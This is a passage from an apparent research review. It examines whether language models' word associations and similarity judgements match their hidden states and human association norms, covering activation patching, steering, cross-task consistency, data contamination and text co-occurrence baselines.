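of them. For forced choice this is 626²/5,000, or about 78 words. For free association it is 22²/18,621, or about 0.03. Real answers are not random, but PPMI discounts the popular words that many cues have in common. Many pairs of cues therefore have a similarity at or near zero, whether the two words are slightly related or not related at all.

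Two further results fit this account. First, Schiekiera and colleagues compressed each row of the table to between 100 and 600 numbers, so that two cues could count as similar even if they shared no responses, as long as their responses tended to occur with the same cues. The compression hardly affected forced choice but improved the match for free association, and stronger compression helped more. The random walk on the human norms made up for missing overlap in a similar way. Second, the two tasks did equally well, at about .50, within the 71 nouns for quantities. Such words probably evoke one another, as *hour* does *minute*, which would fill in the table. The gap between the tasks was widest for nouns about thinking, at .32.

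None of this excludes the first explanation, because the two tasks also have different instructions. In forced choice, the model is told to pick words that are similar or closely related, and the researchers compare its answers with a measure of similarity. In free association, it is told to give whatever words come to mind. Forced choice is closer to the explicit judgement about language that Hu and Levy distrust, yet its results match the hidden states better, perhaps because both the task and the hidden-state table concern similarity.

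A researcher could separate the explanations by filling in the free-association table. With an open model, they could compute the probability of each of the 5,000 nouns as an answer to the free-association prompt, including nouns that would never appear in 126 runs, so that every cue had a value in every column. If the correlation rose from .18 to near .43, the empty cells would explain the difference. If it stayed low, that would mean free association does depend on something else.

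The opposite test would reduce the forced-choice data. The model could choose among the 626 selected words in further rounds until about 22 remained for each cue. If forced choice then did no better than free association, its earlier advantage came from the amount of data. To find out whether the wording matters, the researcher would also swap the questions, asking the model to list the most similar words without candidates and to pick its first associations from a list.

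### A word has many hidden states

The averages so far combine four contexts and every layer after the first set of word vectors, but the results vary greatly among them. For forced choice, the mean correlation was .35 with hidden states from web sentences and .46 with those from either set of task instructions. The correlation peaked about 72% of the way through the network with web sentences and about 30% of the way through with the other three contexts. Correlations ranged from .08, for Qwen2.5 with web sentences, to .55, for Gemma 2 with the forced-choice instructions. Researchers who looked at only one of these cases could have concluded that behaviour reveals a model's representations rather well or hardly at all.

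A prompt that singles out one word probably produces a hidden state that reflects the word's general meaning. In a web sentence, *bank* refers to a particular bank, and its hidden state also reflects the topic and the grammar. Averaging 50 such states mixes several senses, but that does not make the average a worse representation. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) used the hidden states of ten models to predict 58 properties of words, such as how emotional or concrete people find them. The average over 50 sentences predicted these human ratings better than a single question about the word's meaning did, even though averaged sentences were the worst context for matching a model's choices.

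Layers differ in a similar way. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that information about a word's frequency was easiest to extract from earlier layers, and information about its emotional tone or concreteness from later ones. The final layer was never the best for any property in any model. This also casts doubt on BERT's low score in the comparison above, since an earlier layer might have done better. Schiekiera and colleagues took BERT's vectors from the final layer, with each word placed after the phrase "This is a".

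Context can reverse the relation between two words. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, arranged unrelated nouns in a ring, with *apple* and *orange* on opposite sides, and gave Llama 3.1 8B a long series of neighbouring pairs from it. At layer 6, the model's hidden states for the two fruits were still fairly close, as expected from ordinary English. Around layer 26, they were nearly opposite, as in the ring. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the days of the week in scrambled order, the same hidden states followed the normal weekly cycle along their two main directions and the new order along the next two.

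The change can also occur without an artificial task. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a statement a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can look non-factual in the model's hidden states by the end. A researcher can therefore measure "the model's representation of *orange*" only at a specified layer and in a specified context.

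A model's behaviour also depends on how the question is asked. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) had three models judge which of two round objects was more similar to a third, in size or in kind. A pumpkin, for example, is closer to an apple in kind but to a yoga ball in size. When not told which to use, the models leaned towards kind. A table of forced choices made without that instruction would therefore not show what the models can do when asked about size.

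### Why a correlation is not enough

Even if a later study found a correlation of .9 between free associations and hidden states at some layer, that would not show that the hidden states cause the model's answers. Both could independently reflect the same patterns in the training text. The researchers also read the hidden state at the cue, whereas the model produces its answer at the end of the prompt, after further computation that may use only part of the information in that state.

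The reverse inference fails too, since a low correlation does not show that the hidden states are irrelevant. A small example makes this clear. Let two words have the hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is zero. Now change the layer so that it adds the second number to the first, which gives (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. If the next layer subtracts the second number again before doing anything else, the model's output is exactly what it was. In general, for a hidden state *h*, the weights *W* that read it and any reversible transformation *Q*,

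$$Wh=(WQ^{-1})(Qh)$$

so the answers stay the same while the similarities change.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out what this freedom allows in two-layer linear networks. Many of the solutions to a task permit almost any pattern of similarities between hidden states. The paper includes a network that places items from a hierarchy correctly even though its hidden states form the outline of an elephant when plotted. Networks with the same hidden similarities can also compute different functions. However, networks that must keep working when noise disturbs their weights have much less freedom, and their hidden similarities must reflect the task. Simulations with nonlinear networks gave consistent results. The proof doesn't cover language models, but they may well be under similar pressures, which would help explain why eight of them from different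 developers resemble one another so closely.

The correlation also gives more weight to some features than to others. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to report both a simple and a complicated feature of its input perfectly. The simple feature accounted for more than half of the variance in the hidden states and the complicated one for about 5%. In a similarity analysis, this network looked almost the same as one that had learned only the simple feature. If a model's associations depend on features that account for little of the variance, similarities based on those associations could correlate weakly with the hidden states even though the hidden states determine every answer.

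The same problem affects the .74 for the average of the other models. Schiekiera and colleagues use it as a reference and say that forced choice recovers roughly 58% of its alignment (.43/.74), but in terms of variance explained the figure is only about a third. More importantly, Lampinen and colleagues warn against treating the similarity between two systems as the most any comparison could achieve. Models may agree on the simple features and represent the complicated ones in incompatible ways, so a score close to .74 would not mean that the answers had captured everything important.

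A model may also fail to use structure in its hidden states. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a random walk over a grid of words, much like Park and colleagues' task. The hidden states came to reflect the grid's layout, and the models could continue the walk. When the walk appeared in the user's message and the models had to begin a reply before naming the next word, they did much worse, although their hidden states reflected the grid just as clearly. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation inert, meaning that a researcher can read it but it plays no causal role in the response.

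Lampinen and colleagues adopt a standard from the philosophy of neuroscience that addresses both problems. A pattern of activity counts as a representation of something if researchers can reliably read information about that thing from the pattern, and if changing the pattern changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. Schiekiera and colleagues partly met the first condition. They acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational and call for experiments to test the second.

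### Changing the hidden states

The simplest such experiment is activation patching. The researcher runs a model on one text, saves a hidden state, and substitutes it for the corresponding one while the model processes another text. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) applies this to words with two meanings, such as *bank*, in contexts that favour one or the other. Swapping hidden states in the early layers had little effect on the predicted words. After a swap in the late layers, about 97% of the predicted words matched those for the other context, even though the late hidden states for the two contexts had looked similar. A small difference between vectors can therefore change the output, which is another reason to interpret cosine similarities with care. The late-layer result is less surprising if the swap was made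 at the position where the model predicts its next word, because little computation remains after that to undo the swap.

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B an association task in which it matched *black* and *white* with words such as *revolver* and *wallet*. It paired *black* with the negative, guilty or weapon-related words in 97.3% of cases. They then patched its hidden states for *black* and *white*, replacing them with those from the phrase "Race: black and white". The figure fell to 71.2%, and patching worked best in the early layers. The model seems to treat the two words as colours by default, and Sun and colleagues think its safety training takes effect once it represents them as races.

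This is good evidence that a cue's hidden state affects the associations. It is weaker evidence about similarity, because the experiment replaced the whole vector at once and any part of it could have been responsible. If Sun and colleagues are right about the safety training, the new answers may also reflect caution from that training rather than a change in what the model associates with *black*.

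Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, come closer to testing whether the geometry itself matters. They located 32 directions in the hidden states of two Llama models, each running between opposites such as *ugly* and *beautiful*. They found each direction by averaging the differences between ten pairs of antonyms. The positions of 360 words along these directions had correlations of between .3 and just over .8 with human ratings. Some of the directions also lay close together, and people's ratings on the corresponding scales are likewise correlated.

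They then moved a word's hidden state **w** along one direction **f**, by a third of its own length:

$$\mathbf{w}'=\mathbf{w}+0.33\,\|\mathbf{w}\|\,\mathbf{f}$$

and asked the model about another scale, for example whether it associated *piano* more with *soft* or *hard*. If the angle between the two directions has a cosine of 0.5, the move also shifts *piano* along the second direction, by half as much. Should the model use that second direction to answer, a push towards *beautiful* ought to make *piano* softer, and a larger cosine ought to produce a larger effect. Kozlowski and Boutyline found this pattern. They changed only the hidden states of the word itself and left the position of the answer alone, so they could not have forced the answer directly.

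The effects of steering were about a tenth as strong in the 70-billion-parameter model as in the 3-billion one, including on the scale the researchers were trying to change. They conclude that the large model is harder to steer rather than that its directions are more independent. That is plausible, but it leaves open how much a large model relies on these directions without steering.

A push of a third of a vector's length is large. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares large pushes with changes of the size that models produce naturally, on other tasks, and finds that the natural-sized changes had almost no effect at a single layer. The paper also tests pushes of equal length in different directions. In Llama only the intended direction worked, with an effect of 0.82 against −0.03 for a direction meant for another task. In a second model the intended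 direction also had an effect, 0.54, which on its own would have seemed to confirm the hypothesis, but the direction meant for another task had a slightly larger one, 0.67.

Attempts to steer similarity judgements have had limited success. Studdiford and colleagues tried three ways of altering hidden states to make models judge the round objects by size or by kind, and all three worked less well than stating the criterion in the prompt. They suggest that some components researchers can identify in a model may not drive its behaviour. The methods could also have failed because they were too crude, so their failure is weak evidence against a causal role for the hidden states.

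All of these association and similarity experiments gave the model words to choose from. To test free association, researchers could move the hidden state of *beach* at one layer part of the way towards that of *doctor*, by a distance typical of those between the model's own hidden states. They would then collect a few hundred responses to the cue. If similarity between hidden states helps to produce the associations, *nurse* and *hospital* should become more common in proportion to the distance moved, while moving the same distance in a random direction should not have that effect. Repeating the test across layers would show where the responses depend on this similarity, which may not be where the correlation is highest.

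## Whether different tasks find the same concepts in a model

A researcher who can't see a model's hidden states can still check one behavioural test against another. If a model has a stable arrangement of concepts, with *tortoise* close to *turtle* and far from *hammer*, any good test should reveal it, whether the model lists properties, rates pairs of words or gives associations. Psychologists call agreement between tests of the same property convergent validity.

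Disagreement is harder to interpret, since every test adds errors of its own. Let ρ be a test's reliability, meaning the share of the variation in its scores that is not error. If two tests have reliabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂, the variance they appear to share is

$$r^2_{\text{observed}}=r^2_{\text{true}}\,\rho_1\,\rho_2$$

Two tests of the same thing share only 45% of their variance if their reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.5. Low agreement between tests may therefore mean that the model has no stable concepts, or just that one of the tests is unreliable.

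### Three tasks and thirty words

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, seem to have been the first to check a language model in this way. They used three tasks, none of them free association, to measure the similarities among 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians, such as *chisel* and *gecko*.

The human feature data came from an older Belgian study, in which about 1,000 Dutch speakers listed features of objects and animals and four raters then judged which features were true of which items. For the triad task, 18 American online workers chose which of two words was more similar in meaning to a third, making 3,600 choices in all. Ten online workers also rated the similarity of all 435 pairs on a scale from 1 to 7.

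From each task, Suresh and colleagues built a three-dimensional map of the 30 words, in which similar words lie close together. To compare two maps, they used a Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and rescales one map until it fits the other as closely as possible. The shared variance is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\|y_i-\hat y_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|y_i-\bar y\|^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the position of word *i* in one map, $\hat y_i$ is its position in the fitted map, and $\bar y$ is the centre of the first map. The human maps from features and triads shared 96% of their variance. Features and ratings shared 84%, and triads and ratings 72%.

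This is strong agreement for tests that differed in language and country as well as in task. But the choice of words made it easier to achieve. Suppose a map puts the tools at +1 and the reptiles at −1 on one axis, with some scatter of variance *v* around each point. If two maps have the split between tools and reptiles in common and nothing else, their shared variance is roughly

$$\frac{1}{(1+v_1)(1+v_2)}$$

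With a variance of 0.1 in each map, the figure is 83%, even though the maps disagree completely about which reptiles are alike. The human maps from triads and ratings did show a sharp split between the categories and little structure within them.

Suresh and colleagues then gave the tasks to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. They asked it five times to list each item's features, which produced 580 different features, and then asked whether each item had each feature, a total of 17,400 yes-or-no questions. GPT-3 also answered the same triads as the human participants and rated the same pairs. The table shows the percentage of variance that GPT-3's maps shared with the human ones.

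| GPT-3's task | Human features | Human triads | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 89 | 78 | 89 |
| Triads | 82 | 80 | 69 |
| Ratings | 32 | 14 | 51 |

GPT-3's features and triads shared 72% of their variance, but its ratings shared less than half with either. Its features shared much more variance with people's ratings (89%) than with its own. Suresh and colleagues conclude that concepts are coherent across tasks in people but not in the model. They also write that GPT-3's triads failed to align with the human data, which is hard to reconcile with the 69% to 82% in the second row.

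### A missing core or a badly used scale

The paper's explanation is that a word in a language model may have no meaning apart from its context, because its vector changes with that context. If so, a new instruction could rearrange the model's concepts. In some theories of human memory, by contrast, one central store of concepts guides behaviour in every task and is largely protected from the demands of any particular task.

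The results do not fit this explanation well. A model without a stable core should be inconsistent across every pair of tasks, but most of GPT-3's inconsistency involves one task, the ratings. Its features and triads came from very different prompts and still agreed as well as people's triads and ratings did. But they agreed less than people's features and triads did, so some inconsistency remains to be explained.

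The ratings may have been a poor test for GPT-3. They were also the least consistent task for people, even though the human map averages the ratings of ten people. Suresh and colleagues do not mention repeating any of GPT-3's ratings. More than half of the pairs (225 of 435) combined a tool with a reptile, so the map becomes much noisier if the model's ratings for pairs like *hammer* and *toad* vary between 1 and 3. In the formula above, if the scatter in the rating map has a variance of 1 and the other map's is still 0.1, the shared variance falls to 45%, even though both maps separate the two categories.

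Other evidence suggests that models of that period were bad at using such scales. De Deyne (2024), in *Evaluating human-like similarity biases at every scale in Large Language Models*, also tried GPT-3.5, GPT-3's successor, and found that it had trouble rating distant pairs because it found no relation between the words. Instructions also affect ratings. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models' ratings of sentences generally agreed better with people's when revised instructions asked for a number and a short justification.

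Suresh and colleagues used one prompt per task, and changing the wording can considerably alter a model's choices. When they had some models reason before answering, the maps became more like the human ones, but agreement between tasks improved in only some of these models and never came close to the human level.

Two smaller models, FLAN-T5 XXL and FLAN-UL2, did the triad and rating tasks but not the feature task. Both judged a shovel to be more similar to an alligator than to a spanner, and FLAN-UL2 answered another triad with *dangerous*, which was not one of the options. Errors like these show that a model can't do the task reliably, but they are weak evidence about how it arranges its concepts.

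All 30 words name concrete things, which is a further limitation. A short commentary, *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories in humans and LLMs*, argues that people's experience of seeing and handling such things gives them the stable core that models lack. Suresh and colleagues mention a similar possibility. If this is right, people should be less consistent across tasks for abstract words. De Deyne's data suggest otherwise, at least for two tasks. Similarities from the SWOW associations predicted people's triad choices slightly better for abstract words (a correlation of .82) than for concrete ones (.76).

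### Newer models on one task at a time

GPT-3 is old for a language model, and newer models might be more consistent across tasks. But most later studies compare a model with people on a single task, which doesn't test this directly.

In the largest of these studies, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (2025), Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues gave triads to 77 open models to find out which features of a model's design and training make its similarity judgements more like people's. The triads used 128 words for objects, including animals, food and furniture. Each model made 35,000 choices, and the researchers compared the resulting map with one based on 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people.

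The shared variance ranged from 2.5% for GPT-J, a model from 2021, to 49.2% for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 14B. Even the highest figure is far below the 80% that GPT-3's triads shared with people's in the earlier study. This is probably because it is much easier to match people on two very distinct categories, as in the earlier study, and surely not because GPT-3 was more humanlike.

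Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of a humanlike map, even after the researchers controlled for the other features. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, for example, the shared variance was 10.4% without instruction tuning and 45.9% with it. The width of some of a model's internal layers and the length of text it can process also predicted how humanlike its map was. The number of parameters made no clear difference after controlling for these features. The main results were similar for 213 emotion words.

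Part of the benefit of instruction tuning probably comes from learning to answer the question at all, as the models' scores correlated at .68 with their results on an instruction-following benchmark. The finding still matters for convergent validity, because instruction tuning also seems to make models' answers to open questions less varied. It could therefore bring a model closer to people on triads but further from them on free association.

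A newer model isn't necessarily more humanlike on this task. GPT-5.4, which Studdiford and colleagues included as a rough upper limit, scored lower than some of the open models, and FastText's fixed word vectors did notably well. In contrast, *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) reports that larger models' ratings of 766 words on ten scales were closer to people's. Model size explained about 16% of the variation in similarity to individual raters, but the study covered only five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1.

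De Deyne's study comes closer to comparing tasks. It used three sets of 100 triads: abstract words from the same category, concrete words from the same category, and remote triads such as *hyena*, *radish* and *somersault*. Forty people judged each set, choosing the most related pair in each triad. GPT-4 saw all three words, explained how they were related, and then rated each pair from 0 to 20. In a second condition it saw only two words at a time and rated how related they were, and in a third it rated how similar they were. The table shows how GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's choices.

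| Source of the predictions | Abstract | Concrete | Remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, three words at a time | .77 | .81 | .84 |
| GPT-4, relatedness of two words | .81 | .74 | .85 |
| GPT-4, similarity of two words | .79 | .77 | .80 |
| Human associations (SWOW) | .82 | .76 | .76 |

GPT-4 predicts people's choices well in every format, and De Deyne describes the results as robust to the change of task. This makes it less likely that models in general can't use a rating scale. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 is consistent across tasks, because it answered with numbers from 0 to 20 in all three conditions. De Deyne also compared each format with people and not with the other formats. If two sets of answers correlate with the human choices at *a* and *b*, their correlation with each other must be at least

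$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

For the first two rows, this guarantees only .25 for abstract words, .20 for concrete words and .43 for remote triads. The real values are probably much higher, but we can't confirm that from the table alone.

GPT-4 also does less well on finer distinctions. De Deyne cites a study by Han and colleagues in which GPT-4's similarity ratings correlated with people's at only .38 to .60 within most categories, including reptiles and tools.

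Another approach checks whether a model's judgments match the examples it produced. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then judged, in a separate query, whether it was a true example. On a scale where 0 means no contradictions and 1 means as many as random answers would give, the scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.64. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar method and also corrects for chance. If a model's answers are consistent on 90% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%, its corrected score is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. These studies test whether a model applies a rule or category consistently. A model could be perfectly consistent in this sense and still place *gecko* near *toad* in one task and near *snake* in another.

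None of these studies repeats the three-task comparison, and nobody seems to have published one for recent models. We therefore don't know whether current models are as inconsistent as GPT-3 appeared to be.

### Bringing in free association

To extend the conclusion of Suresh and colleagues to free association, a researcher would need one model's associations and its answers to another task for the same words, along with human data for both. Most of the human data already exists. People's associations agree well with other people's triad choices (correlations of .76 to .82 in the last row of De Deyne's table), even though no two words in a triad were directly associated in the norms.

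Studies of how well models' associations predict human judgements don't test whether those associations agree with the model's own judgements. For instance, GPT-4o's associations predicted people's relatedness ratings about as well as human associations did, but this doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have rated the pairs the same way.

Zhang and Ma made the largest comparison of this kind. Their paper is mainly about "digital twins", models prompted to answer as particular people, but this part used the existing SWOW and LWOW answers. They predicted each word's human ratings by averaging the human ratings of the words with the most similar associations. The ratings covered four properties: how pleasant a word is (valence), how exciting it is (arousal), how much in control it makes people feel (dominance), and how concrete it is. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual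 ratings, for 8,725 words in the first three rows and 10,662 in the last.

| Property | Humans | Mistral | Llama | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | .859 | .813 | .770 | .795 |
| Arousal | .687 | .636 | .597 | .615 |
| Dominance | .747 | .703 | .664 | .690 |
| Concreteness | .863 | .821 | .776 | .833 |

The models' lack of variety can't fully explain why their associations predict people's ratings of words less well than human associations do. Llama gave about seven times as many different responses as Haiku in LWOW, yet its predictions were worse than Haiku's on every property. Human associations also have an advantage because the ratings came from people too.

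A model's associations could correlate weakly with its other answers even if both tasks draw on the same concepts. Free association finds words that go together, while a question about similarity finds words for the same kind of thing. In a triad from *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), people sometimes matched *cat* with *meow*, whereas models more often matched it with *rat*. The paper bases this comparison on a few examples and calls for a larger study. If this pattern holds generally, a model could link *cat* to *meow* in free association and to *rat* in a triad without any change in its concepts. The task compared with free association should therefore ask about relatedness, as De Deyne's triads did.

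Empty cells in the table of associations could also lower the correlation, as they may have done in the comparison with hidden states. In the study by Suresh and colleagues, the raw feature lists are the closest equivalent to free association, because GPT-3 listed whatever features it produced for each item. These lists filled only 786 of the 17,400 cells in the table of items and features. GPT-3 then answered a question about every cell, a step that free association lacks. This raised the number of filled cells to 7,845, and the resulting map was closer to the human ones.

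Schiekiera and colleagues have most of what the test requires, since they gave the same models both free association and forced choice with the same nouns. Their comparison of each task with the hidden states doesn't show how well the tasks agree with each other. By the formula above and its counterpart for the upper limit, their average correlations of .43 and .18 are consistent with a correlation between the tasks of anywhere from −.81 to .97. They have published all their trials, so anyone can calculate the agreement directly, but interpreting it would require forced choices from people, which they did not collect.

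## Agreement with human norms without human-like cognition

If a model's associations match people's, it is tempting to conclude that the model organises words as people do. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The model gives similar responses to people.
2. People's responses depend on how human memory stores and retrieves words.
3. Only a system that stores and retrieves words in a similar way would give similar responses.

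The argument that a model has human-like cognition because its responses resemble people's assumes that only a similar system would give similar responses. This is its weakest premise, and the argument fails without it. Whether the responses are similar also depends on the measure, since a model can predict people's relatedness ratings well and still give far fewer different answers than people do. Nobody doubts that people's responses depend on their memory, although we can't use the norms to separate what people have stored in memory from how they search it.

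Let *H* stand for the hypothesis that the model is human-like in this sense, and *M* for a match with the norms. According to Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(H|M)}{P(\text{not }H|M)}=\frac{P(M|H)}{P(M|\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}$$

If only systems with human-like cognition could match human norms, a match would prove that a model has it. Suppose instead that systems with human-like cognition would match the norms 90% of the time and other systems 60% of the time. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that a model has human-like cognition should then raise that estimate to only 27% after seeing a match.

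Systems that work very differently from people can reproduce human data. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) describes training GPT-4o mini on the times people took to recognise 3,000 English words, after which it gave useful estimates for other words. The model makes each estimate by writing a number, which need not involve anything like recognising a word quickly or slowly. In *To Words and Beyond* (2026), models' predictions of how well people remember particular words and sentences were at first unrelated to the human results. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples was generally enough to bring them into line with those results, but so few examples can hardly have given the models a human memory.

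In both cases the researchers trained the model on human data. A match without deliberate training on such data would be more impressive, provided it had no simpler explanation. The norms may have been in the model's training data anyway, ordinary text may already contain the associations, or general properties of words may make any two sets of answers look alike.

### Memorised norms

Anyone can download SWOW, so developers may have included it in a model's training data, knowingly or not. Researchers call this data contamination. As Conde and colleagues explain, a model trained on people's concreteness ratings for *table* and *freedom* may reproduce them without being able to rate other words as people would.

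No published study seems to have tested directly whether a model has memorised word-association norms. The nearest evidence concerns psychological questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found signs that models had memorised several popular ones, with stronger signs in larger models of the same family. The amount of memorisation is hard to measure because no model is known to have been trained without the questionnaires, so the paper used low-scoring models as a baseline. When asked to produce key words from the questionnaires, models at the 10th percentile succeeded 16% of the time for a personality inventory and 41% for a questionnaire about values, though memorisation may explain some of these successes too.

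Association norms are probably harder to memorise than questionnaires, because SWOW has over a million trials, while a questionnaire has a few dozen items that many websites repeat. In the comparison of five tasks, the best prompted model found the most common human response for only about 36% of cues, fewer than it could have if it had memorised the whole table. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but a model could still have memorised the responses to some cues, or be influenced by norms it can't recite.

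Conde and colleagues suggest three ways to check for contamination. With a fully open model such as OLMo, researchers can search the training data. With a closed model, they can use software that tries to detect whether the model has seen a particular text, although it may miss some cases. They can also test the model on data it can't have seen.

It can be hard to tell from a search of the training data whether a model has already seen the test material. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) used shared sequences of tokens to check this for the passages in reading experiments, and acknowledges that the method misses slightly altered copies. Association norms pose a further problem, because associated words such as *beach* and *sand* appear together in many ordinary sentences. A search would have to look for traces of the table itself, such as its column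 headings or rows that list a cue with one participant's three answers.

New data would provide a better test. A researcher could choose English words that are not among the SWOW cues, collect a hundred people's answers to each, and keep them offline until the models have answered too. The new cues might simply be harder, so a second group of people should answer both the old and the new cues. If *A* is the percentage of cues for which a respondent group's top answer matches the norms, the sign of memorisation is

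$$D=(A^{\text{model}}_{\text{old}}-A^{\text{model}}_{\text{new}})-(A^{\text{people}}_{\text{old}}-A^{\text{people}}_{\text{new}})$$

Suppose the model's agreement falls from 40% on old cues to 30% on new ones, while the second group's agreement falls from 75% to 73%. *D* is then eight percentage points, which the difficulty of the new cues can't explain. If the model's agreement also fell by two points, there would be no sign of memorisation.

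The German norms provide an imperfect version of this test. They appeared in 2026, so the published table can't be in the training data of an earlier model, but outsiders can't verify when a model's training data ends. The project had also been collecting answers online since 2012, and Aeschbach and colleagues report that since 2024 the website has offered participants a comparison of their own answers with the most common ones. Some of the results were therefore visible before publication, though only to people who took the test.

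A model could also translate what it remembers from the English norms, since many of the most common responses are the same in both languages. This kind of leak can be hard to detect. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) reports that models contaminated with test material in other languages scored lower than a clean model on one standard test for memorisation, so that test would have missed the contamination.

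The German data contain some model output as well. Other methods of spelling correction left 2.83% of the responses doubtful, and Aeschbach and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to correct them. They gave it the cue and the participant's other two answers as context, so it may occasionally have replaced an odd answer with one that a language model would be more likely to produce. Its accuracy on a test set was 66%. The published data include the original responses, so a researcher can undo these corrections before testing a model.

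Poor agreement in German would also be ambiguous, because the model might have memorised the English norms or might have learned less German. Good agreement with norms that were absent from the training data would rule out memorisation, but the model could still have learned the associations from ordinary text.

### Associations in ordinary text

Words that people associate tend to appear near each other in writing. *CLAD* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites an early demonstration by Spence and Owens, who paired cues with their most common responses and with unrelated words of the same frequency. In a million words of English text, the associated pairs occurred together much more often than the unrelated ones.

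Lin and colleagues used this tendency to build a database of Chinese associations without asking anyone for a response. In a corpus of over 400 million words from newspapers, books and online posts, they counted how often any two of 84,674 words appeared in the same clause, sentence or paragraph. Raw counts favour common words, so the database uses measures that adjust for each word's frequency, much as PPMI weights do for the responses in human norms.

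Lin and colleagues compared their database with norms in which 200 Taiwanese students answered each of 1,200 cues. They report that the associations in the text were similar in strength to the human ones, but their test was lenient. For example, ten students (5%) answered *music* with *classical*, so this response counted as covered if *classical* was among the top 5% of the associates of *music* in the database. The average word has 401 associates when the counts are by clause and 4,516 when they are by paragraph, so the top 5% contains about 20 words for clauses and 226 for paragraphs.

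The database predicted priming, or how quickly people recognised a word after a related one, better than the human norms did. It is a table of word counts with no memory to search and no concepts to organise, yet it passes a test that researchers have used to validate networks built from models' answers.

Text-based word vectors are a harder baseline to beat on some tasks than on others. In the German study, Aeschbach and colleagues compared human associations with fastText's word vectors. The best vectors derived from human associations had an average correlation of .73 with people's relatedness ratings, against .49 for fastText. fastText did better at predicting ratings of individual words, including how pleasant or concrete they are, explaining 67% of the variance on average against 60% for the associations. Together they explained 72%, so each contains some information that the other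 lacks.

Zhang and Ma found that models' associations predict people's ratings of emotional tone and concreteness. Fixed vectors learned from text can also predict such ratings, so the finding doesn't show that a model has anything more human-like than those vectors. The evidence for human-like cognition would be stronger if models' associations predicted the ratings better than text statistics alone do.

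A researcher could build a fair baseline by taking an open model with public training data and counting which words appear together in that data. They could then draw a hundred answers to each cue from these counts and score them as they score the model's answers. The most informative cues would be those for which the most likely answers differ between the counts and the human norms. If the model's answers matched the human norms on these cues, and the cues were new, neither simple counts nor memorised norms could explain the agreement, though more complicated statistics of the text still might.

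People also learn from language, which complicates the objection. Lin and colleagues quote the psychologist James Deese, who thought that nearly all the basic principles of association come from the order of events in experience. If hearing two words together builds an association in people, then people and models share at least one way of learning. But writers may also put words together partly because they already associate them, and Lin and colleagues leave the direction of influence open. If writers' associations shape the text, a model can reproduce the results of human memory without having a similar memory.

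### Frequency and concreteness

Some similarities between people and models may not require human-like cognition. Rodriguez and colleagues compared each response's frequency in Wikipedia with that of its cue. Whether the response came from people or from one of the three models explained only 0.9% of the variation in the ratio between the two frequencies, and 0.3% of the variation in how concrete the response was relative to the cue.

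Even a respondent who ignored the cue would share the tendency of people and models to answer rare cues with more common words and very common cues with rarer ones. On a logarithmic scale,

$$\log\frac{\text{response frequency}}{\text{cue frequency}}=\log(\text{response frequency})-\log(\text{cue frequency})$$

Someone who always answered with words of medium frequency would give responses that were more common than rare cues and rarer than common cues. People and models came fairly close to this, since cue frequency and response frequency correlated at only .16.

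The scale for concreteness creates a similar effect. It runs from 1 to 5, so no response can be more concrete than a cue rated 5 or less concrete than a cue rated 1. Responses to very abstract cues are therefore bound to be more concrete than the cues on average. The correlation of .50 between the concreteness of cues and responses is better evidence, because a respondent who ignored the cues would produce a correlation of about zero. That correlation still doesn't require human-like memory, since concrete words probably tend to appear near other concrete words in text. Shuffling the responses among the cues and repeating the analysis would show how much of the similarity depends on actual associations.

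People give fewer different responses to concrete cues than to abstract ones. Rodriguez and colleagues report that Abramski and colleagues did not find this pattern in models.

### Kinds of response

Models and people can also have similar totals but give different kinds of associations. A paradigmatic response is a word that can replace the cue in a sentence, as *cat* can replace *dog* in "the dog is asleep". A syntagmatic response is a word that often appears with the cue, as *bark* does with *dog*. Two studies from 2025 seem to conflict on which kind models give more often.

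Vintar and Javoršek studied 40 emotional words in Slovene, half of them positive, such as *freedom*, and half negative, such as *death*. The human answers came from the Slovene version of SWOW. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and GaMS, a smaller model with extra training in Slovene, each gave three answers to the question "What does the word X remind you of?" The overlap with the human answers was 23.3% for Claude, 18.3% for Llama and 14.2% for GaMS.

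These figures correspond to 28, 22 and 17 of the 120 answers each model gave. Each percentage has a standard error of three to four points, so the gap between Claude and Llama could easily be due to chance. Vintar and Javoršek note that the overlap between people is usually no more than 40%, so the models' overlap is less poor than it looks.

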